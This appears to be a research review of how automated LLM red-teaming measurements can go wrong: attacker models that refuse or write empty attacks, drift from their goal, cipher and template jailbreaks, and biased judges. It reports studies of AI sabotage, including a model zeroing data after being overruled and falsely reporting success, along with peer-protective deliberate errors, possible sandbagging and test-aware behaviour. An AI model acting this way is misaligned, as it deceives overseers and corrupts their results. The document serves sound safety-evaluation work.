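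Liu and colleagues take the fall from 25.27% to 7.21% as a sign that their training reduces the refusals. But the two Llamas differed before the training began. The stripped version had given safe answers to only 1.4% of the toxic prompts in one benchmark, so it probably learned many of its refusals during the game. This fits their observation that safety training can carry over from one role to the other because both roles share parameters, so a model that learns to refuse as a defender may start refusing as an attacker.

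How often an attacker model refuses also depends on the task and its framing. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models tried to break into a vulnerable computer system 400 times under instructions that described the work as an authorised security test. Any refusal ended after one follow-up message about the authorisation. However, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studied requests from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, found that stating an authorisation did not reliably reduce refusals and might increase them. Neither study asked models to write jailbreaks, so a tester can't assume their refusal rates apply to that task.

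An earlier draft of the break-in study reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The researchers withdrew the figure after discovering that the "refusals" were failed calls to Anthropic's overloaded servers. Badly formatted output can cause similar confusion. When Rahman and colleagues sampled 300 conversations to test their judge, they had to discard 21, at least some of them because a model had used the wrong format. A tester therefore has to read the attacker's logs before estimating r.

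All of these figures are for older or smaller attacker models. Published data on how often the newest frontier models refuse to write jailbreaks is hard to find, so GPT-4's 85% may be a poor guide to an attacker model chosen today.

### Attacks that go soft or lose their goal

Rahman and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.3 70B failed as an attacker in two ways. Sometimes it refused openly and ignored the output format, which stopped the program. At other times it filled in every field correctly, including the next prompt to send, but the prompt contained no real attack. It could then talk with the target at length without ever trying to get anything harmful from it. Better instructions made these empty attacks rarer but did not eliminate them.

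Rahman and colleagues suggest forcing the model to follow the format, which would keep the program running after an open refusal. But this may make the measurement worse, because a model that has to fill in the fields may write an empty attack instead of refusing openly, which would hide the failure from the tester.

The formula counts softened attacks as delivered, so they lower a but don't change r. Suppose the attacker model never refuses but softens 70% of its attacks until they can't succeed, and the rest succeed 30% of the time. The measured rate is 9%, below the direct rate of 10%, with zero refusals. None of the three accounting rules would change this score.

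Owiredu-Ashley saw goal drift in 30-round trial conversations while developing ADVERSA. After about 15 rounds, the attacker's messages began to drift from its goal and take on the target's polite, helpful tone. By rounds 20 to 30, they contained thanks for the target's insights and no harmful requests. He attributes this to the attacker's training on single prompts. As a conversation gets longer, more of the text in the attacker's context comes from the polite target, and the attacker's output shifts towards that style. For the main experiment, he cut the conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to mirror the target. He doesn't report a drift rate, and he changed the length and the instructions together, so it's unclear how much each change helped.

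A longer attack may therefore be weaker in its later rounds, which matters most when the tester scores only the last answer.

Drift can also appear within five rounds. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label each attacker prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Some failed attacks became too aggressive early, and others were still too mild near the end. The mild endings were more common against GPT-OSS 20B than against Qwen2.5 7B. But successful attacks also tended to start with safe prompts before becoming more harmful, so a mild prompt indicates drift only if the attack never returns to the original request.

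The same study tested whether the attacker's messages had helped the target answer safely. The researchers took conversations in which the attack had failed, deleted one earlier exchange at a time and asked the target to answer the final prompt again. In 5.9% of cases the new answer was harmful, which suggests that the deleted exchange had helped prevent a harmful answer. This is an upper estimate because the target's answers vary, and some of the final prompts would have succeeded on a second try with nothing deleted.

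An attacker model can also make a request more objectionable than the tester intended. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used one model to simulate the user in tests of other models for the UK AI Security Institute. Because it was instructed to look for misbehaviour, it sometimes altered harmless tasks. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving pedagogical advice. The targets sometimes refused, and Souly and colleagues had to rewrite the instructions to get a fair comparison. In a red-team test, a change like this would make the target look safer even though the original request might have succeeded.

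Goal drift doesn't always lower the score. Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone against a defender that never changed. The attacker kept winning, but by the end only about 60% of its rewritten prompts still matched the original request in being harmful or harmless. It used one tactic in 86.3% of its sampled attacks and kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the original request had been. If the judge checks only whether an answer is harmful, an attacker can score well by replacing a difficult request with an easier one. Drift is more likely to cause an inversion when the judge compares the answer with the original request, or when the new prompt is harmless.

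Some developers now train attacker models not to hold back. *SEMA* (2026) first tunes the attacker to stop refusing, then rewards it for answers that are harmful, detailed and address the original request. The reward treats refusal and drift as separate problems, which is sensible because a model that never refuses can still drift from the original request.

### Removing the attacker's safety training

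Many researchers avoid attacker refusals by using models without safety training or by removing that training. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, fine-tuned 22 open models to comply with harmful requests before using them as attackers, so that refusals would not affect the comparison. They ran four kinds of attack on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 50 harmful requests and up to 25 tries for each.

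Once refusals were mostly eliminated, more capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success was more closely related to scores on the social-science parts, such as psychology, than on the scientific and technical parts. Success against a given target fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models were exceptions and resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability.

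An attacker model that refuses nothing can therefore still make a target look safe if the attacker is weak. This makes it more plausible that the tree search in the comparison of 11 attacks lost to fixed templates partly because its attacker model was small. But Panfilov and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of a target's capability from that of its safety training, because newer models tend to have more of both. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore come from the targets' real resistance to attacks.

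A more capable attacker model can also be less willing to attack. Suppose a strong attacker refuses 85% of requests and succeeds on half of the rest, while a weaker one never refuses and succeeds on 20%. If the attacker's refusals are counted as safe responses from the target, the strong attacker's success rate is only 7.5%. Switching from the weaker attacker to the stronger one could then raise the target's safety score from 80% to 92.5%, although the target has not changed.

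Franco also used uncensored attackers in his tests of Claude models, so that attacker refusals would not distort the results. But he used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and he warns that his results compare target-attacker pairs. The newer attacker may partly explain why persuasion worked so much better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Comparisons between attacks on the same target avoid this problem, because the attacker model was the same.

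An attacker model can still refuse after its safety training is removed, as the fine-tuned model in ADVERSA and the stripped Llama in the self-play study both did. It may also attack poorly. Panfilov and colleagues checked their fine-tuning by sending the attackers harmful requests directly, which shows that a model will answer such requests but not that it can keep pursuing a goal for 20 rounds.

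### Could an attacker model fail on purpose?

An attacker model might also hold back deliberately, writing weak attacks while appearing to cooperate. There seems to be no published evidence that any model has done this in a red-team test, or that anyone has properly tested for it. Ordinary safety training is a simpler explanation for the empty attacks by Llama 3.3 70B, although they look like deliberate underperformance. Rahman and colleagues do not claim that the model was hiding anything.

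The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where the model's earlier objections to an experiment had been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the data with zeros so that the procedure had no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200. Several of those ten interfered without permission but told the team.

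These rates can't be applied to red-teaming, because Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that would produce bad behaviour and refined it against a few models, including Gemini. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, the result shows that at least one widely used model can covertly undermine a task it has objected to. This is relevant to red-teaming because many models object to writing attacks.

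Souly and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They gave four models safety research to do, with opportunities to sabotage it, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused, but openly, which a tester can correct for much more easily than hidden sabotage. Souly and colleagues caution that they could have missed a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught.

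An attacker model might also hold back to protect its target, which is another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model, in some cases by deliberately introducing errors into their work. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, also found this behaviour, but models protected a human employee at risk of dismissal about as much as an AI agent at risk of shutdown, which makes a special loyalty among AI systems less likely. In both studies the other agent faced shutdown, whereas a red-team target usually faces only a lower score. Nobody has shown that the risk of a lower score is enough to make an attacker model hold back.

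## Did the target recognise the attack, or fail to understand it?

A serious attack can reach the target and still produce less harmful output than the plain request. The target may recognise the form of the attack and refuse whatever it contains, or it may fail to decode the request and so give a harmless answer. In a long conversation, it may refuse more as the attack goes on. All three lower the attack success rate, but they offer very different protection against a real attacker.

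### Refusing the form of an attack

Developers can train a model on known jailbreaks until it refuses anything that looks like one. Maple and colleagues point out that such a model may reject a jailbreak prompt even when the request inside it is harmless, and may then score better with an attack than without one.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, looked for this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each in three forms: as plain text, inside a template that announces an encoding but leaves the text unchanged, and inside the same template with letters replaced by look-alike characters. The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused.

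| Target model | Plain text (harmful / harmless) | Template only (harmful / harmless) | Template and look-alike letters (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

Llama refused nearly everything in the encoded form, harmful or not. Most of this effect came from the template, which raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83% even with no letters changed. The template had little effect on Qwen. All four models could decode 88% to 98% of the look-alike text, so an inability to read it explains few of these refusals.

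Mistral refused 37% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in encoded form, an inversion much too large to be chance. A test that used only harmful requests would therefore make it look far safer under attack. But its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 64%, so much of the apparent gain came from a general tendency to refuse requests in this format.

Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 after successive stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, its refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% on encoded harmful requests and from 79% to 48% on encoded harmless ones. On the harmful requests alone, the model looked slightly less safe, although it had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

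A defence can catch attacks without refusing prompts because of their form. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector of harmful requests that flagged 78% of harmless but provocative prompts when they carried a jailbreak template. Once its training data included harmless prompts in the same template, the detector flagged none of the provocative prompts and still caught every harmful one.

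The static attacks in Franco's study, which included encodings and role-play, almost never worked. In 46,956 attempts against each model, his stricter panel of judges confirmed 80 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 from Claude Fable 5. Both models may have recognised these familiar forms, but a model that decoded each request and refused its content would produce the same counts. Either way, the protection did not extend to tree search, which succeeded on 8.5% of the same requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5.

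Part of the difference between those two rates comes from missing replies. During tree search, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. On the prompts that each model answered, the attack success rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. A missing reply prevents harm as well as a refusal does, but it doesn't show whether the attack's form or its content triggered it. With persuasion, however, Fable 5 remained much safer even on the prompts it answered, with a success rate of 0.7% against 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

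### Failing to decode the request

An encoded attack works only if the target can decode the request and then doesn't refuse it. If D is the share of requests that the target decodes, and R is the share of decoded requests that it refuses, then roughly

attack success rate = D × (1 − R)

Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for such attacks. A model below it can't make sense of the prompt, so its answer is harmless whether or not it has any safety training. A model above it complies unless its training taught it to refuse encoded requests too. An invented example with three models shows how success can rise and then fall:

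| Model | Decodes, D (%) | Refuses after decoding, R (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Medium | 80 | 25 | 60 |
| Strong | 98 | 95 | 5 |

The weak and strong models get almost the same score. If both gave harmful answers to 10% of plain requests, both would show an inversion, although only the strong one refuses because of its safety training. The fall at the end depends on that training, since a capable model without it would stay near the top of the curve.

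Zhang and colleagues captured all three outcomes with a second encoding, which used letters from a bold mathematical alphabet.

| Target model | Could decode the text (%) | Refused harmful (%) | Refused harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 100 | 44 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 86 | 9 |

Mistral got a perfect score because it couldn't read the text and refused all of it, so a refusal doesn't prove that the target understood the request. Tülu and Llama could read everything, but they refused far fewer harmful requests than in plain text, where both had refused more than 90%. Qwen read the text and refused almost as many harmful requests as it had in plain text. The four models are about the same size, so the experiment doesn't show that a model passes through these stages as it becomes more capable.

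Other studies show parts of the curve. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) tested layered ciphers on four models. Only GPT-4o, probably the largest, could decode the harder ones, and it was the only model on which the extra layers clearly raised the success rate. Adding ciphers can also make an attack less successful. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), success rates fell once attacks stacked four randomly chosen ciphers, apparently because the models could no longer recover the request.

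The evidence for the later fall is less direct. *MetaCipher* (2025) tried 21 ciphers on 12 models and found that attacks succeeded much less often on reasoning models than on the others, with one exception. Reasoning models probably decode the ciphers at least as well, so the most likely explanation is that they refuse more often after decoding.

An effective attack can also look weak because the target often fails to understand it. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that asked for the answer in a simple cipher. The cipher made no notable difference to the success rate over all attempts, but almost doubled it among attempts where the model had understood the question.

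A model that can't decode an attack is safe from that attack for now, but the attacker can choose a simpler encoding, and the model's successor may decode the original. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to science exam questions and measured how much accuracy each Claude model lost. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The results show that this accidental protection disappears as models improve, but the experiment measured correct answers, not refusals, so it doesn't show how often the newer models would comply with a harmful request.

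Maple and colleagues suggest that the threshold may explain why encoding attacks did poorly in their benchmark. It is a less natural explanation for the benchmark's negative resilience gaps, because the smallest models should fail to understand attacks most often, and all three negative gaps occurred in larger models.

### Growing warier over a conversation

In Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA experiment, three of the four successful attacks reached 5, the score for full compliance, in the first round. The fourth went from 1 to 4 in the second round, after the attacker reframed the request. The other 11 conversations ran for all ten rounds. Their scores varied at first, then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten, and none rose steadily under pressure. Owiredu-Ashley considers this consistent with the targets detecting persistent hostile intent and hardening their responses.

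The average score for each target was also flat or falling after the second round, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a successful attack ended the conversation, which removed the most compliant replies from later averages. Scores also settled within the failed conversations, which this removal can't explain. The attacker may have tried its best ideas first, which would produce the same pattern even if the target never changed.

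Fifteen conversations are too few to settle the question. Even if we treat the 11 failed attacks as independent trials, the true chance of a late success could be as high as 24% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). The experiment had only one conversation for each goal and target, so it also can't show whether any particular model grows warier. It does show that sustained pressure from this attacker added little.

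A larger set of conversations supports the same conclusion. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports an average success rate of 54.7% after five turns, but only 6.64% when the target had refused the first message. The target refused the first message in 29% of conversations, which implies a success rate of about 74% in the rest. Some of this difference must come from the requests, since a request that the target refuses at the start is probably harder to get answered in later turns too.

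To separate the effect of an earlier refusal from the difficulty of the request, a tester has to send the same request after different conversation histories. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) did this with nine commercial models and 60 requests, sending each request ten times in every condition. The request either opened the conversation, followed a harmless factual question, or followed a more extreme version that the model was expected to refuse. The table shows how often four of the models complied.

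| Target model | Asked first (%) | After a harmless question (%) | After the more extreme request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The more extreme request made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less compliant, as we would expect if they were growing wary, but it made Opus 5 and three other Anthropic models more compliant. The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, so the drop can't simply be a reaction to detecting an attack.

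Jordan's requests were for a critical opinion about an institution, not for dangerous information, so compliance may not increase for other kinds of requests. No model became significantly more compliant with requests from public benchmarks that the models had sometimes refused, and Opus 5's compliance with them fell by 13.3 percentage points.

An adaptive attack that keeps rewriting its prompts within one conversation may therefore do worse than one that starts a new conversation each time. This might be why Amazon's Nova models looked much safer in conversations than against single prompts in Cisco's tests, although Cisco's results can't confirm it. The protection works against an attacker who stays in the same conversation, but the attacker can avoid it by opening a new one unless the provider also monitors the account.

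### Suspecting a test

Contrived wording might also lead a model to treat a request as a test and behave better than it would with an ordinary user. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests written in a jailbreak style. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible test of the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible test by the user of the model's safety.

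Some requests probably invite both suspicion and refusal. Giving every request equal weight narrows the compliance gap between no suspicion and a suspected safety test from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had contained no such suspicion. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the predicted direction, and in the main comparison, compliance differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about testing abilities and one about testing safety. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite signs, apparently because compliance and refusal are mixed up there.) This is good evidence that the kind of suspicion matters, but it doesn't show how much more the model refuses than it would with no suspicion.

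A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested may affect refusal less than the processes behind that suspicion. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model mentioned a test, and held 5,000 of them at their usual level for other text. Mentions of testing almost disappeared. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of the stated suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct effect on refusal.

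However, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), artificially increasing a model's awareness that it was being tested sometimes made it more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

To cause an inversion, the attack would have to arouse more suspicion than the plain request. Zhuang and Aranguri tested only jailbreak-style requests, chosen because they aroused the most suspicion, so their results can't show whether an attack does this. If suspicion caused their whole 45-point gap, an attack that made suspicion of a safety test 20 points more common would raise refusals by nine points. That would be enough to turn a small positive resilience gap negative, though this hasn't been shown to happen.

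### Robustness or narrow recognition?

A target that judged requests only by their content would treat the plain and disguised versions alike, so its resilience gap would be zero rather than negative. If the target understood the attack, and the inversion is not due to chance or measurement error, then the attack's form or the conversation around it must have caused the inversion. An attacker could then get the harmful answer by dropping the disguise.

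The best argument for calling this robustness is that someone who hides a request inside a jailbreak is more likely to mean harm. Many plain requests are ambiguous, especially about subjects such as sexual content, so it may be sensible to answer the plain version and refuse the disguised one. Models also respond to more than alarming wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 59% for harmful requests without alarming words and 12% for harmless requests with them. But in another set of results from the same study, the refusal rate for harmless requests with alarming words reached 59%, so wording can still matter a great deal.

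The evidence is stronger for narrow recognition, where a target that refuses one form of attack may still comply with another. Llama refused 98% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters but only 59% of those in bold letters, although it could read both. In *MetaCipher*, at least one of the 21 ciphers worked on 45% of requests even against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant reasoning model tested.

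Narrow recognition still has some value, because many attackers copy published jailbreaks and may give up when those fail. Maple and colleagues say a future version of their benchmark may test refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form separately from those triggered by the hazard. This would show how much of each negative gap comes from recognition alone.

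## Can the judge reverse the order?

The judge can cause an inversion in the published scores even when the target model gives more harmful answers under the stronger attack. This happens if the judge misses enough of those answers, or flags enough harmless answers to the direct requests as harmful.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it labels harmful, and the **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it labels harmful. A perfect judge has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

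Suppose that a share a of the responses is truly harmful. The judge correctly flags TPR × a of all the responses and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − a) of them, so on average

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both use this formula to show how a judge can mislead. If the judge has the same error rates on two attacks with true success rates a₁ and a₂, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

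measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × (a₂ − a₁)

For any imperfect judge, TPR − FPR is less than 1, so the measured difference between two attacks is smaller than the true difference. But the order stays the same as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. For example, a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% turns true rates of 10% and 15% into measured rates of 26% and 29%.

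Unequal errors can reverse the order. In this invented example, the judge handles plain answers well but misses many of the disguised ones that the attack produces:

| | Direct requests (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10 | 15 |
| True positive rate | 95 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 5 | 2 |
| Harmful responses flagged, as a share of all responses | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Harmless responses flagged, as a share of all responses | 4.5 | 1.7 |
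| Measured success rate | 14.0 | 10.7 |

The better attack now looks worse. If the judge had made errors at the same rates on answers under attack as on answers to direct requests, the attack would have scored 18.5%. The missed harmful answers lowered its score by about five percentage points, and the smaller number of false alarms lowered it by another two and a half. A tester who checked only accuracy would probably have approved the judge, since it labels 95% of the answers to direct requests correctly and 92% of those under attack.

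A judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each model and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The rates differ because most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms on the first model and missed harmful answers on the second.

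They also cite real cases. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm, although they rarely made that mistake with other models. Another judge flagged answers that contained only the model's internal control markers.

### Random errors and systematic ones

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's most common verdict on the same pair. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the result of all 50 trials 95% of the time.

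These figures probably overstate the problem for safety tests, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and used small, older judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

This inconsistency adds noise to the measured rate without favouring either attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated tests, 4.7% of the labels changed. If changes at that rate are equally likely in both directions, they typically move a success rate by about two percentage points in a test of 100 requests and by about 0.2 points in a test of 10,000.

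A bigger test doesn't reduce systematic error. In the example above, 1,550 requests per attack would give the tester an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. Running the judge again doesn't help either, because a judge that can't decode an encoded answer will usually fail on every run.

Random errors by the judge become systematic under a best-of-K rule, which counts a request as broken if the judge flags even one of its K responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each harmless response has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 50 harmless responses produce at least one false alarm 39.5% of the time. The rule therefore makes whichever method had more tries look more successful, even if the extra tries produced nothing harmful. If the direct request had 50 tries and the attack had one, false alarms alone could make the attack score much safer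 than the direct request.

### One set of attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. The table combines their results for the three target models, so each rate is a share of 150 cases.

| Attack | Refusal phrases (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Qwen3-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Layered science fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
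| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Direct requests | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. The first judge only checks for refusal phrases, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. If at least one response contains none of them, the request counts as broken, even if that response doesn't answer it. The Qwen3 judge also counts a refusal as a failed attack, but scores every other response on how specific and convincing it is.

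Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translation attack, one for each request. In 31 of them, the model had simply translated the request back into English, apparently treating translation as the task. A scoring model had picked these 50 responses for the classifier, which labelled 40 of them harmful. At least 21 of those 40 must therefore have been mere translations.

The largest inversion in that study was on Vicuna, where the translation attack beat direct requests by 100% to 30% when scored by refusal phrases and by 80% to 4% when scored by the classifier, but lost by 6% to 24% when scored by Qwen3. Qwen3 is probably the most accurate of the three judges in this case. If so, the attack really did fail, because the target misunderstood it, and the other two judges wrongly scored it as a success.

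Layered fiction shows the opposite pattern. The classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3 found 56. The small inversion that the classifier showed on Vicuna disappears with Qwen3, which puts the attack ahead by 32% to 24%. The classifier would produce this result if it failed to recognise harmful content inside a story. But Nguyen and colleagues can't say which judge was wrong, because they had no human labels for these responses and, as they point out, the judges may define success differently.

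Other studies have found similar disagreement. *PandaGuard* (2025) reports that, for every type of attack, a refusal-phrase rule gave much higher success rates than three language models judging the same outputs. The rule's agreement with the models was only 0.07 to 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Translation can also lead a judge to miss harm. In an example from *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a target was asked to translate a harmful text and did so faithfully, without a warning. One safety judge labelled the response safe, and another labelled it unsafe, matching the human reference label.

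Many judges have only two labels, safe and unsafe, and an incoherent answer fits neither well. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) adds a third label for invalid answers. GPT-4o labeled 129 of Llama 3 8B's answers in Swahili as unsafe, 88 as safe and 94 as invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if the invalid answers count as safe and 59% if they are left out. An attack that produces a lot of gibberish can therefore rank higher or lower depending on how invalid answers are counted.

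In the same study, two other judges gave similar overall results. Across about 3,150 responses in ten languages, GPT-4o labelled 13.3% unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 15.2%, and they ranked the languages in a similar order. Two judges can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual responses, but using one of these judges instead of the other would have changed few conclusions.

### Do judges make different errors on different attacks?

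When judges disagree, at least one of them differs from the tester's definition of harm. A tester who wants to know whether a judge could reverse the order of two attacks needs the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate on each attack separately, measured against human labels. Few studies publish these rates.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) addresses this gap by comparing six widely used judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The first contains 400 responses from four models under five attacks. The second contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, excluding outright refusals. People labelled 73 of the 330 successful. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences in their scores would reflect their methods.

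The best judge was JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates the answer's quality, came second on both sets. JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the second set, it agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, and only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

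Working back from these percentages gives the number of errors on the second set:

| Judge | Successes found, of 73 | False alarms, of 257 | Measured success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | 0 | 22.1 |
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3 |
| StrongReject | 65 | 15 | 24.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 25.8 |

JailbreakBench misclassified 48 responses, but its measured rate is within four percentage points of the human rate because the two kinds of error largely cancel out. A tester can't assume the errors would cancel to the same extent for every attack.

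Mu promised to examine whether the judges were consistent across attack families but reports no error rates by attack, so the study doesn't show whether any of these judges could reverse the order of two attacks. The two datasets allow a rough check because they cover mostly different attacks. JADES found about 91% of the successes in the first set and 92% in the second. If the first set's error rates applied to direct requests and the second set's to an adaptive attack, true success rates of 10% and 15% would be measured as 14.3% and 17.1%, which keeps them in the right order. This is mildly reassuring about JADES, the best judge, but averages over several attacks can hide a large error on one of them. Mu also cautions that both datasets are in English and that each came from a team that had proposed one of the six judges, JADES among them.

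*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The researchers tested four open models with 100 harmful requests, sent directly and under four attacks, and kept only the responses that one judge had flagged. People labelled 6,642 of these and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the target model. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

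That judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right 88.3% of the time in Mu's first dataset. The main reason for the difference is probably that the bleaker study included only responses that one judge had already labeled harmful. This excluded the easy refusals, so the harmless responses that remained were ones that looked harmful. The "coin flip" therefore describes judges' accuracy on hard cases, and they would do better on a typical mix of responses.

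Even so, the study contains a reversal measured with human labels. Best-of-N makes random changes to the text of a request and may draw up to 10,000 responses. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack, but it dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction is somewhat harsh because it assumes that each success rests on one flagged response, when a request with several is more likely to include a real success. It also leaves out harmful answers that the first judge missed, since nobody labelled those.

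In the comparison by He and colleagues, random text changes also did very well with 100 tries per request, though some of that success may come from accumulated false alarms. False alarms make an attack with many tries look stronger than it is, so they will hide an inversion more often than they create one, unless the direct request got the extra tries.

### A scorer and a panel of five

Franco's tests of Claude models also contain evidence that a judge's errors depend on the attack. During each attack, one model scored the target's answers and flagged apparent successes. A panel of five models from five companies then judged all 6,840 flagged attempts, and Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of the five agreed.

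The panel confirmed between 15.5% of flagged attempts, for iterative refinement on Opus 4.8, and 93.8%, for tree search on Fable 5.1. Dividing the number of confirmed successes by the share confirmed gives roughly what the success rates on Opus 4.8 would have been without the panel.

| Attack on Opus 4.8 | Flagged by the first scorer (%) | Share of flagged attempts confirmed (%) | Final success rate (%) |
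|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | about 49 | 15.5 | 7.66 |
| Tree search | about 16 | 54.4 | 8.52 |
| Persuasion | about 5 | 55.2 | 3.00 |

According to the first scorer, iterative refinement was three times as successful as tree search. After the panel's review, it was slightly behind. Fable 5's results reversed in the same way: iterative refinement fell from about 16% to 4.7%, while tree search fell from about 8% to 5.0%. The final differences are small, and iterative refinement covered only part of the request set, so the safest conclusion is that the panel erased a large lead.

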